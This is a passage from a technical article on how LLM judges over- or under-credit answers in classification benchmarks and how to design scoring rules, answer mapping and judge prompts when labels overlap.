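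The judges graded exam answers, not category labels, and their own verdicts supplied part of the ground truth. If at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct, which settled 553 of the 600 items. A mistake that almost every judge made would therefore have counted as correct, so this method would miss a general tendency to accept neighbouring labels. The researchers settled the other 47 items by hand. On those, the judges were right only 64.4% of the time, and 78.2% of their errors were false acceptances.

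LLM judges similarly tend to overrate search results. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models decide whether passages were relevant to a search query, and compared the verdicts with human ones. Depending on the model and dataset, the models overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated 2% to 11%. On a four-grade scale, they overrated 45% to 67% and underrated 5% to 12%. Part of the imbalance may come from the mix of passages, since a passage in the lowest grade can't be underrated.

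The graded results resemble the problem with neighbouring labels, because the models often moved non-relevant passages up to a middle grade but rarely to the top one. They were also about as confident in their false acceptances as in their correct ones, so confidence scores would not reliably have flagged the errors. When Yu and colleagues added the text of the query to non-relevant passages, Gemma gave most of them the top grade, though Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. If shared wording in category names has the same effect, a judge may accept "annual crop" for "permanent crop" partly because both contain "crop".

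Thakur and colleagues had reported the lean in 2024. They assumed that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise accepts the answer with probability P₊. A P₊ above 0.5 means that the judge tends to accept when it would otherwise be unsure. In terms of the two error rates,

sensitivity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

specificity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

P₊ was between 0.69 and 0.99 for seven of the eight judges listed, and 0.19 for the other, JudgeLM 7B. GPT-4 Turbo had P_c = 0.87 and P₊ = 0.69, which gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 91%. The weaker Llama 2 70B had P_c = 0.66 and P₊ = 0.99, which gives a sensitivity of nearly 100% but a specificity of only 66%.

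Yet the judges that agreed best with people made more false rejections than false acceptances. The two findings are compatible, because the number of each type of error depends on how many answers are correct. If 80% of the answers are correct, a judge with GPT-4 Turbo's error rates wrongly rejects about 3.2% of all answers and wrongly accepts about 1.8%. If 50% are correct, it wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects. The balance of errors in *SLMJury* (2026), where 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges were false acceptances, also depends on the share of correct answers.

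The worked examples in a judge's prompt can make it accept too many answers. In an experiment on video questions, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*) kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the prompt. When three of the four showed an accepted answer, the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted 86.0% of the answers on one dataset and 83.0% on another, while the human consensus accepted 56.5% and 63.5%. When three of the four showed a rejected answer, the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human consensus on both datasets.

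Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to an existing lean towards acceptance. But with balanced examples, the judge's total number of acceptances was also close to the human total, which doesn't suggest a strong lean. The totals were close despite many errors. On the first dataset, one balanced prompt led to 40 false acceptances (46% of the wrong answers) and 42 false rejections in 200 verdicts, which nearly cancelled out. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because the experiment used only one acceptance-heavy set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types.

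A judge's bias toward accepting answers can be much stronger when a task has many acceptable answers. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Category labels leave less room for interpretation, so these rates probably don't apply to them.

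### Judges that reject too much

Some judges make the opposite error and reject correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested a judge that was given a list of reference answers and returned a yes-or-no verdict on answers to factual questions. The judge accepted 2.7% of the wrong answers but rejected 19.8% of the correct ones. In the development data, this kind of judging produced 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances, mostly because the reference lists were incomplete.

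Incomplete references should cause less strictness in classification, where the reference label names the category and the judge only has to recognise other wordings for it. But they are not the only cause. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) collected error rates for programs and models that check answers. On a set of mathematics problems, one LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting correct ones, so the low acceptance rate may not hold for natural mistakes.

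Judges can also err in different directions on the same benchmark. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well models remember facts about a user, one judge tended to penalise incomplete answers and extra details, while DeepSeek-R1 more often accepted wrong answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a sharper contrast on the 124 items where at least 90% of their judge designs, but not all, agreed. GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. Gemini may have favoured answers from a model by the same company.

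A judge that is strict on average can still be lenient towards neighbouring labels. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of neighbouring answers and no distant ones. If only 4.5% of the wrong answers in a test are neighbours, its false acceptance rate is 0.6 × 4.5%, or 2.7%, the same as for the strict judge of factual answers. About 71% of model A's errors name the neighbouring label, so the same judge would accept about 43% of all the model's errors.

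## Deciding which answers deserve credit when labels overlap

A judge that accepts "annoyance" when the label is "anger" inflates the score only if "annoyance" is wrong, which depends on the rule for what counts as correct. In the original version of the invented emotion example, the judge accepts 800 of model A's 1,000 answers.

In the table, the answers and verdicts stay the same and only the rule changes. For the third rule, suppose that annotators find the neighbouring label acceptable for 100 of the 250 texts where model A gave it, and that the judge accepts 60% of the neighbouring labels the annotators accept and 60% of those they reject.

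| What counts as correct (invented data) | True accuracy (%) | Judged accuracy (%) | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reference label, word for word | 60 | 80 | 20.0 |
| The reference category in any wording | 65 | 80 | 15.5 |
| The reference category, plus the neighbouring label where annotators accept it | 75 | 80 | 9.5 |
| Either label of a neighbouring pair | 90 | 80 | 0.5 |

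The judge's score is 20 points too high under the first rule and 10 points too low under the last, because the judge rejected 100 neighbouring labels and 5 synonyms that the last rule accepts as correct. People who disagree about whether this judge is lenient may therefore be disagreeing about which labels deserve credit.

### Five kinds of overlap

Some labels are synonyms, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop" in ImageNet. The benchmark should list such pairs in advance and accept either label when the other is the reference answer. A pair belongs on the list only if nobody can describe an item that fits one label and not the other. "Mine" and "quarry" fail this test, because an underground mine is not a quarry.

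Other labels overlap because one includes another. Kisel and colleagues point out that in American English "weasel" can mean the whole weasel family, which includes three other ImageNet classes: mink, polecat and black-footed ferret. In such cases, benchmark designers should define the broad label to exclude the narrower ones, and give no credit for "weasel" on a photo of a mink. An answer that implies a broader label, as "pug" implies "dog", deserves credit if the label set has no separate category for it.

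An item can also have several true labels. One ImageNet photo shows a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble, but its original label is only "sunglasses". The fair rule is to accept any label that annotators have confirmed for that photo. Each photo needs its own list of accepted labels, since "T-shirt" is wrong for most other photos of sunglasses. A judge that reads only the answer and the reference label can't apply this rule, because it has no information about what else is in the photo.

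Similar categories may not overlap. Annual and permanent crops look alike from above, but a wheat field is an annual crop and an orchard is a permanent crop. An answer that confuses the two should get no credit, even if the mistake is understandable. Benchmark designers who want to recognise near misses can report them separately.

Finally, experts sometimes disagree about which label applies, for example whether a court "criticized" an earlier decision or "questioned" it. In these cases, benchmark designers should accept every label that at least a fixed share of annotators consider reasonable. If annotators treat two labels as interchangeable on nearly every item, designers should merge them.

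Two labels can be interchangeable on some items but not on others. A furious comment should be labeled anger, not annoyance, while a mildly hostile one could reasonably be labeled either. A single list of interchangeable labels can't capture this difference, so some benchmarks need a set of acceptable labels for each item.

### When exact match is the faulty measure

Exact match is a poor measure when most items have several true labels. imSitu, a collection of 126,102 images of activities, gives each image one of 504 verbs as its reference label. Its creators typed each verb into Google's image search and used that verb as the label for the images it returned. A search for "drawing" can return an image that "teaching" describes equally well.

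In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025) built a more permissive answer key. They gave Llama 3.2 90B, a language model that reads images, the full list of verbs and asked it to pick every verb that accurately described each image. They added the reference verb if the model had left it out. They then used a smaller Llama model to turn each image-verb pair into a vector.

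The researchers first clustered each verb's pairs by the similarity of these vectors, so that different senses of the verb would fall into different clusters. Then they merged similar clusters across verbs. This produced 655 clusters with an average of 1.59 verbs each, and the average image belonged to 3.61 clusters. An answer counts as correct if its verb appears in any cluster that contains the image.

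GPT-4o mini, choosing from the 504 verbs, scored 17.3% by exact match. Its score rose to 20.5% when the researchers also accepted synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and to 39.2% when they used the clusters. Of the clusters' gain over exact match, 5.0 points came from verbs in the same cluster as the reference verb, which Yao and colleagues count as synonyms. The other 17.0 points came from verbs that describe the image from another perspective, such as "performing" for a marching band, so a list of synonyms would have missed most of the additional answers.

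To find out whether those answers deserved credit, the researchers checked the answers for 100 random images by hand. They also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether each verb described the image. The table shows five of the eight set-ups they compared. In the first two, they trained a classifier on imSitu's own labels.

| Classifier | Exact match (%) | Clusters (%) | Human check (%) | GPT-4o as judge (%) | GPT-4o mini as judge (%) |
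|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained | 34 | 47 | 49 | 57 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, trained | 62 | 79 | 82 | 90 | 88 |
| GPT-4o mini, with verb list | 16 | 39 | 56 | 75 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, with verb list | 16 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini, without list | 18 | 48 | 61 | 80 | 77 |

Exact match was 15 to 43 points below the human check in all eight set-ups. It also ranked ResNet-50 well above GPT-4o mini, while the human check ranked them in the reverse order. A likely reason is that ResNet-50 had learned from imSitu's training images which verb the search engine tends to attach to a picture. Exact match is the wrong measure here of whether a model can describe an activity.

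But the LLM judges were wrong too. GPT-4o mini's accuracy estimates were 5 to 22 points higher than the human checkers' in all eight set-ups. In the third row of the table, GPT-4o accepted 75 answers when only 56 were correct, so it accepted at least 19 of the 44 wrong ones. The prompt didn't include the reference label, so the task differed from the one most judges in classification benchmarks perform. But the human checkers also accepted any verb that fitted the picture, so the result still shows that a judge can inflate a score even under a very permissive rule.

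The clusters were closer to the human check than GPT-4o mini's verdicts in seven of the eight set-ups, but the comparison is less favourable to them on individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57 between the clusters and the human checkers and 0.40 between exact match and the checkers. GPT-4o's agreement with the checkers depended on the prompt. Its alpha was 0.63 and 0.62 in two runs with the same prompt, and 0.47 and 0.58 with two other wordings, so it agreed with the checkers better than the clusters did in three of four runs.

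The clusters also depend on a language model, Llama 3.2 90B, which selected the verbs for each image. It made some clear mistakes, such as listing "typing" for a picture of someone shouting. The grouping added other mistakes by putting "sitting" and "standing" in one cluster, so "standing" could get credit for a picture of someone driving.

The answer key may favour the model that wrote it. When the models answered without a list, GPT-4o mini scored 61% and Llama 3.2 90B scored 55% in the human check. Scoring with the clusters reversed their order, with GPT-4o mini at 48% and Llama at 55%. The sample is small, but a benchmark shouldn't use an answer key written by one of the models it ranks.

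### Relabelling the items by hand

Human annotators can build the answer key instead. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photos from 625 of the 1,000 classes, mostly leaving out wild animals that only an expert could identify. They asked trained annotators to record every ImageNet class visible in each photo. The annotators gave one label to 57.8% of the photos, several to 37.9% and none to 4.3%. For 9.5% of the photos, they gave at least one label but not the original one.

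Their scoring rule combines several labels per photo with a list of equivalent classes. Let Lᵢ be the set of new labels for photo i, and let E be the list of equivalent pairs. The set of acceptable answers is

Lᵢ* = Lᵢ plus every label b for which some label a in Lᵢ forms a pair {a, b} in E

If pᵢ is the model's answer and there are N photos, then

accuracy = (1 ÷ N) × Σ αᵢ

where αᵢ is 1 if pᵢ is in Lᵢ* or if Lᵢ is empty, and 0 otherwise. For a photo labelled "laptop", both "laptop" and "notebook computer" score 1. The formula adds only direct partners, so a chain of near-synonyms can't connect two labels that nobody has paired.

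With the new labels, the scores of the five language models rose by 6.0 to 10.8 points. PaliGemma 2 gained the most, from 37.1% to 47.9%. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, fell from 90.1% to 90.0%, and its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. The researchers applied the list of equivalent classes to the old labels too, so the language models' gains don't come from synonyms.

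Part of the gain arises because the formula counts any answer as correct when a photo has no valid label. This adds 4.3 points to every model's score under the new labels, and it helps weak models most, because they would have got more of those photos wrong. Leaving the photos out would lower PaliGemma 2's new score from 47.9% to 45.6%, but EVA-02's only from 90.0% to 89.6%. Excluding them is the better rule, because a photo without a correct answer can't be used to test whether a classifier is right.

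Careful relabelling doesn't settle every case. The researchers had annotators review the photos whose original label was missing from the new labels. The annotators saw the old and new labels and the answers of two models, without knowing which was which. When GPT-4o's answer conflicted with the new labels, the annotators adopted it about half the time, either alone or alongside other labels.

This may partly reflect the influence of seeing a plausible answer. It also gives the two models an advantage, because an equally good answer from a third model was less likely to be on the list.

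The number of acceptable labels also depends on how hard annotators look for them. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that 33.3% of images have several labels in a newer relabelling of ImageNet, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier ones. It attributes the difference to more exhaustive labelling. A model's score can therefore rise because annotators searched more thoroughly, so scores from different relabellings aren't comparable.

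### How looser rules can hide errors

A looser rule can also excuse mistakes that matter. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested language models on 239 examples of one court decision citing another. The models had to classify how the later court treated the earlier decision. Some errors are much worse than others, because a lawyer who relies on a decision that a later court has overruled can lose a case.

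The benchmark's labels come from an earlier study by Paul Hellyer, who recorded which descriptions of each citation were acceptable. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of them, and 46 of the 239 examples have more than one acceptable description. Demir and Canbaz left out citations that Hellyer had marked as ambiguous. They scored the models on 16 detailed labels and again with those labels merged into five groups.

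"Criticized by" and "Disagreed with by" are separate detailed labels in the same group. The researchers acknowledge that a model that confuses them has still correctly identified the later court's view of the decision as negative. Its answer is counted as wrong under the detailed labels but right under the groups. The best accuracy was 67.7% with the detailed labels (GPT-5-mini) and 79.1% with the groups (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

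Merging the labels into groups raised the top score by 11 points, but a program that ignores the text would get much of that increase. Always answering "Distinguished by", the most common detailed label, would score about 55%, and always answering with the most common group would score about 65%. The best model's lead over a constant answer hardly changed, from 12 or 13 points with the detailed labels to about 14 with the groups.

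Grouping labels can also hide specific weaknesses. GPT-5-mini recognised only 4 of the 36 "Criticized by" examples and none of the 9 "Questioned by" examples. If it gave the missed examples another label from the same group, the merged score would count them all as correct. That would be reasonable for a lawyer who only wants a warning that a decision has been attacked, but misleading for a company that wants to replace the editors who assign the detailed labels.

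Merging labels into groups doesn't remove every disputed boundary. In one example, the later court said that an earlier rule led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The model answered "Criticized or questioned", but the reference label, "Not followed", belongs to the group "Limited or distinguished". Both answers are defensible, but the model scored zero. Accepting both labels for this citation would have fixed the problem without merging two groups that usually differ.

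Demir and Canbaz also measured how serious the errors were. They placed the five groups on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and averaged the distance between the model's answer and the reference label. Confusing an invalidated decision with a neutral citation adds an error of 4 points, while confusing criticism with disagreement adds none. With the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (67.7% to 64.6%) but had a higher average severity error (0.43 to 0.38). Reporting a measure like this alongside accuracy shows how close the wrong answers were without counting any of them as correct.

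### Keeping only items with one answer

Some researchers avoid the problem by removing items that have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues did this when they turned multiple-choice exams into open questions for answer matching, their term for judging with a reference answer. Without the options, many questions no longer made sense or had several possible answers. The researchers kept a question only if two annotators agreed that it was specific enough and had a single correct answer, apart from differences in wording. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

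On these questions, recent language models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a judge can recognise different wordings of one answer, but it provides little evidence about overlapping labels. Chandak and colleagues state that their results don't apply to questions with several correct answers.

Filtering also changes what the benchmark measures. It removed more than half of the exam questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions, where unique answers are more common. In the ImageNet relabelling, keeping only single-label photos would remove 42% of the dataset. PaliGemma 2 scored 39.7% on the single-label photos and 54.6% on those with several labels, while GPT-4o scored 81.1% and 82.3%. Filtering would therefore lower PaliGemma 2's score substantially and GPT-4o's only slightly.

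On an emotion benchmark, the filter would remove the texts that fall between anger and annoyance. The score on the remaining texts would be easier to defend, but it would measure accuracy only on clear cases. Even when the correct answer is clear to people, the judge could still accept a neighbouring label, such as "annoyance" for a plainly angry text.

### Asking annotators for every acceptable label

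The alternative is to keep the difficult items and record all their acceptable labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater can find several ratings reasonable. This rating indeterminacy differs from disagreement between raters, because one person may consider both "anger" and "annoyance" correct.

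Most annotation projects make each annotator choose one label, which hides whether they would accept others. Suppose ten annotators read a text. Four think that only "annoyance" fits, one thinks that only "anger" fits, and five would accept either. If each has to choose one label, the vote could be anything from 9 to 1 for "annoyance" to 6 to 4 for "anger", depending on how those five choose. Asking for every acceptable label would show that nine accept "annoyance" and six accept "anger".

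Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the sets of acceptable labels from single choices alone, unless the instructions told raters what to do when several labels fit. Collecting the sets also separates the annotators' work from the scoring rule. The benchmark can then accept a label for an item if

(annotators who include the label) ÷ (all annotators of the item) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. With τ = 0.5, both labels are acceptable for the invented text. With τ = 0.75, only "annoyance" is.

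The choice also affects which judge looks best. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges against single choices could lead researchers to pick one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge they would have picked using sets. They simulated the sets from existing single choices under a range of assumptions rather than collecting them from human raters, so the 31% shows what can happen, not what usually does.

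Collecting sets of acceptable labels takes more effort from annotators, but a benchmark may not need a set for every item to choose a judge. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct most of the error in choosing between judges. But scoring a classifier item by item requires a set for each item.

### Fixing the rule before scoring

Whoever runs a benchmark can settle these questions before any model answers:

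1. Write down what the score is for. This decides whether a distinction such as "criticized" against "disagreed with" matters to the people who will use the result.
2. Go through the pairs of labels that are close in meaning. List true synonyms as equivalent, say which level of detail a broad label covers, and define the boundary between labels that stay separate.
3. Have at least three people mark every acceptable label on a random sample of items, without seeing any model's answers. If few items have more than one, keep a single reference label and remove or relabel the exceptions. If many do, collect sets for the whole test.
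4. Choose the threshold τ, and exclude items for which no label is acceptable.
5. Require one final answer per item. Otherwise a model can gain credit by naming several labels and letting the grader find the right one.
6. Publish the rule with the label set, then score. If a model's answers later expose a mistake in the rule, correct it for every item of that kind, rescore all the models and report both sets of results.

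People who read a model's errors before deciding which answers deserve credit will notice the errors that look unfair. Each exception they add can only raise that model's score, and they are unlikely to look as hard for answers that the model got right by luck.

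## Building a grader that keeps the labels apart

Once a benchmark has a written rule for which answers deserve credit, a simple program can apply it to many of the answers. If a normalised answer equals one of the item's acceptable labels, it is right. If it equals any other label in the set, it is wrong and doesn't need a judge.

In the invented emotion example, this check accepts model A's 600 exact answers and rejects the 350 that name another label. Only the 50 synonyms go to the judge, which accepts 45. The score is 64.5%, close to the true 65%, whereas the same judge gave 80% when it graded every answer.

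A model that answers in free text may output "irritated" or "upset", which match no label. A grader can map such an answer to a label, send it to a stricter judge, give it partial credit or look it up in a list of synonyms.

### Mapping each answer to a label

Mapping separates two steps that a judge does together, identifying which label the answer means and checking whether that label is right. On ImageNet, Kisel and colleagues first found the class name whose vector was nearest to the answer's, then compared that class with the reference label by exact match. They computed each class name's vector by averaging over several stock phrases that contain the name.

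The first step doesn't use the reference label, so the mapping can't be biased towards accepting the answer. Each answer also gets exactly one label. A program that ignores the items therefore can't score higher, on average, than the share of the most common label. In the invented example with four equally common labels, that share is 25%, compared with the 42.5% that random guessing scored under the lenient judge.

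Kisel and colleagues gave the models all 1,000 class names in the prompt, but some replies were still not on the list. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet's original labels, first with these replies counted as wrong and then with them mapped to classes. The last column shows the same models' accuracy when they had no list and every answer was mapped.

| Model | Replies not on the list (%) | Counted as wrong (%) | Mapped (%) | No list, all answers mapped (%) |
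|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |

Mapping helps most when a model often gives replies that are not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision gained 9.3 points because more than a quarter of its replies were off the list, while GPT-4o gained only 1.0. Dividing each model's gain by its share of off-list replies shows that mapping found the reference label for about 35% of those replies from LLaVA-OneVision and 19% of those from GPT-4o.

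The 38.75% success rate reported for Qwen3-VL is probably too high. It seems to include photos with no valid label, for which the scoring rule counts any answer as correct. Based on the published figures, the rate without those photos would be about 32%.

A low success rate doesn't show that the mapping is bad, because many of the replies were wrong about the photo. To test the mapping itself, someone has to decide what each answer means. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues did this in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models* for 416 answers about plants and animals, placing each by hand in a tree of categories with 10,000 species at its tips. The best single similarity measure chose the same place for only 30.3% of the answers.

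A longer procedure raised this to 47.1%. It first looks for a category name that appears word for word in the answer, starting with the ten most similar names. It then tries shorter runs of matching words. If several categories are still almost tied, it looks for a broader category that contains them. Otherwise it takes the most similar one. Placing an answer in a tree is harder than choosing from a short list, because the right place may be a species, a genus or just "birds". But the result is still a reason to check a mapping before trusting it.

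Forced mapping can also make a vague answer count as correct by luck. Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens" for a photo labelled "lens cap". ImageNet has no class for lenses, so the nearest class could well be "lens cap", and the model would get credit for an object it hadn't named.

The problem is worse when a label set is short. Suppose a classifier answers "unhappy" for 20 sad texts and 20 disappointed ones. The mapping always converts "unhappy" to the same label. If that label is "sadness", the classifier gets 20 answers right without telling the two emotions apart. A judge that accepts "unhappy" for either label would mark all 40 right, so mapping only halves the undeserved credit. With 196 equally common kinds of car, mapping the answer "car" to a single label would be right for only about one photo in 196.

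The remedy is to let the mapping return no label when the nearest label is too far away or the two nearest are almost tied. A language model can also do the mapping, if its prompt allows the answers "none" and "more than one" and doesn't include the reference label. Whoever runs the benchmark should choose the encoder and any thresholds using answers other than the ones being scored. Kisel and colleagues reported each model's results with the encoder that worked best for it, which probably makes the scores slightly too high.

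Mapping suits long lists of clearly different names. It takes little compute, and a fixed encoder gives the same result every time. It is a poor choice for separating "anger" from "annoyance", whose vectors are likely to be close. Another option is to restrict the classifier to the listed names, but Kisel and colleagues note that an earlier method for doing this takes 1,000 times as long with 1,000 classes.

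### Making the judge rule out the other labels

A judge can separate close labels if it is given a list of them. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, the later version of the farm-image study by Ranario and Earles. The judge is given every class in the dataset and should accept an answer only if it fits the reference class and no other.

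The instructions spell out what this means:

- Synonyms and common names count, such as "pennywort" for *Centella asiatica*. So does a specific case that must belong to the reference class, such as a named defect when the class is "Bad".
- A generic answer such as "insect damage" counts only if exactly one class on the list fits it. If several fit, the symptoms described in the answer may settle which one it means.
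- A possible cause doesn't count when the class names a symptom. "Stem borer" is wrong for "dead heart", because other things can cause the same symptom.
- Wilted, dried, rotten and overripe are different conditions, and a related species or disease is still the wrong one.
- The judge must not invent meanings for classes that are only grades, stages or numbers.

Under the rule for generic answers, the grader's verdict depends on the label set. "Insect damage" can be right if the dataset has one class of insect damage but wrong if it has two.

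The judge returns a verdict, a short reason and a confidence score from 0 to 2. If it accepts an answer that differs from the class name, it has to explain why the answer necessarily belongs to that class. In one published example, it accepted "okra" for the class "Ladies finger", a match that fuzzy matching had missed. In another, fuzzy matching had accepted "early blight" for the class "Target Spot", but the judge rejected it because they are different diseases of the same crop.

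The researchers wrote four versions of the prompt and compared their verdicts with those of one human annotator on two sets of answers. The first set was answers on which the first three versions disagreed, and the annotator labelled 282 of them. The second was a sample of 150 answers on which the first two versions agreed, half accepted by both versions and half rejected by both.

| Prompt version | Agreement where versions disagreed (%) | Agreement in the second sample (%) | Wrong answers accepted in the second sample |
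|---|---|---|---|
| 1: original | 49 | 91 | 13 |
| 2: accepts a generic answer if its description points to one class | 36 | 91 | 13 |
| 3: accepts a generic answer only if one class fits; no invented meanings | 74 | 94 | 8 |
| 4: adds rules on causes, similar conditions and related species | 79 | 95 | 7 |

Even a sensible change to a judge's prompt can make its grading worse on some kinds of label. Where the versions disagreed, Version 2 raised agreement on pests and damage from 14% to 82%, but lowered it from 72% to 23% on species and from 49% to 7% on quality and maturity. Anyone who revises a judge's prompt should therefore check each kind of label separately.

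The final judge still made more false acceptances than false rejections, with seven against one in the second sample. The published counts imply that it accepted 69 of the 150 answers, so about 10% of its acceptances were wrong.

Both percentages come from selected samples, so neither estimates the judge's overall accuracy. The first three versions disagreed on only 308 of 8,324 answers, so the 79% describes a small, difficult group. The second sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers by design. All the answers came from an earlier run of one model, Gemma-4-31B, which was also the judge. The researchers wrote the final rules after studying errors on these same answers, so the final version's results are not an independent test. They say the judge's error rate on the full benchmark is unknown.

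A shorter prompt for other label sets could follow the same pattern:

> You will receive a list of labels with their definitions, one reference label from that list, and an answer. Decide whether the answer identifies the reference label and no other label on the list. Accept different spellings, word forms and true synonyms. Reject an answer that means a different label, even a very similar one. Reject an answer so broad that it fits another label on the list equally well. Reject an answer that offers several alternatives. Do not guess what the writer may have meant. First name the label, other than the reference label, that fits the answer best. Then explain in one sentence whether the answer rules that label out. Finish with ACCEPT or REJECT.

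With the four emotion labels, this prompt should lead a judge to accept "rage" for anger and reject "irritated", which fits annoyance better. It should also lead the judge to reject "upset", which could fit all four. The prompt asks the judge to name a competing label so that it compares the labels before deciding. Nobody has tested this prompt, and like any other, it needs to be checked against human verdicts.

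The design fails when two labels mean the same thing. The answer "portable computer" fits both "laptop" and "notebook computer", so the judge would reject it even though it is correct. The benchmark should merge such pairs before the judge sees the list. The design also fails when labels have no meaning. Six of the farm datasets name their classes only by number, so even a perfect description of the plant can hardly match. Very long lists also make every verdict more expensive, and the judge may overlook a competing label in the middle.

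A judge given the full list of labels is most useful when there are few enough labels to define each one properly, the labels are close in meaning, and the answers vary too much for a table of synonyms to cover.

### Separating vague answers from wrong ones

A yes-or-no verdict forces the judge to treat "car" as either a correct identification of a Honda Accord or a mistake. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, gave their judge six choices instead:

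| Verdict | Example answer | Reference label | Points for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Blue-winged warbler | Golden-winged warbler | none |
| Abstain | "I don't know" | any | 1 |
| Generic | Dog | Samoyed | 2 |
| Less specific | Warbler | Golden-winged warbler | 3 |
| Specific | *Passiflora* | Passion flower | 4 |
| More specific | Samoyed | Dog | 4 |

Llama 3 72B judged Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answers on the same very fine-grained car and aircraft datasets as the earlier study of open-ended classification. It labeled 74.5% of the answers generic, 12.8% less specific, 8.1% wrong and only 4.0% specific or better. The earlier study's yes-or-no judge gave the same model a score of 70.4%. The two tests prompted the model differently, so the graded answers were not exactly the same, but the results are still strong evidence that the high yes-or-no scores on these datasets come mainly from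 generic answers.

The less specific answers are informative too. The car labels include the year of production, which is seldom obvious from a photo. If the grader has a separate verdict for answers with the right make and model but no year, they aren't grouped with answers of just "car".

Angheben and colleagues summarise the verdicts with two numbers. Correctness is the share of answers that are not wrong, and specificity is the average number of points among those answers, divided by 4. They then combine the two:

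combined score = 2 × specificity × correctness ÷ (specificity + correctness)

The summary scores are much less useful than the verdicts. Refusals count as "not wrong", so a model that never answers has a correctness of 1. A program that says "car" for every car has a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, for a combined score of 0.67. On the cars and aircraft, three of the four general-purpose models tested with the standard prompt scored below 0.67, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scored 0.69. Anyone using this design should report the share of answers in each group and count only specific and more specific answers towards accuracy.

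More choices also give the judge more distinctions to get wrong, such as whether "warbler" is generic or merely less specific. A second model, Qwen3 30B, chose the same verdict as the main judge for 90% to 92% of the answers, and a much smaller Llama model did so for 69% to 75%. The researchers checked 100 answers per dataset by hand but don't report how often they agreed with the judge. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with human checkers, because models tend to share errors.

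### Lenient verdicts as a training reward

Grading mistakes can matter even more when the verdicts are also used to train a model. Angheben and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 3,000 bird photos by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns to favour those that earn a reward. They varied which verdicts earned a reward and tested the resulting models on flowers, food and pets.

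| Reward during training | Specific or better (%) | Less specific or generic (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5 | 43.7 | 15.4 |
| 1 for specific or better | 56.8 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| Also 0.75 for less specific | 67.5 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Also 0.5 for generic | 64.7 | 22.8 | 12.6 |
| Also 0.25 for refusing | 65.3 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| 1 for matching the most specific of ten attempts | 69.0 | 15.8 | 15.2 |

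The strictest reward produced the most wrong answers, probably because it gave no credit for either a vague answer or a wrong one, so a specific guess could never score lower than a vague answer. Partial credit for broad answers reduced the errors, and the model's answers still became much more specific than before training. In the last row, a generic answer earned the reward only if none of the model's ten attempts at that photo was correct and more specific.

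The trained model from the last row also shows a weakness of yes-or-no judging. On cars and aircraft, its share of answers that were specific or better rose from 4.0% to 26.2%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5%. Its score under the yes-or-no judge fell from 70.4% to 63.8%. The large gain in specificity added little to that score because the judge had already been accepting most of the generic answers.

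None of these rewards gave credit for a wrong label, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge accepts neighbouring labels during training. Training would presumably do less to teach the model the difference between them. The researchers did test random grading errors by moving 25% of the verdicts up or down a level, and the combined score fell only from 0.883 to 0.874. But random errors partly cancel out, unlike a consistent preference for one kind of wrong answer.

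### Partial credit can bring the inflation back

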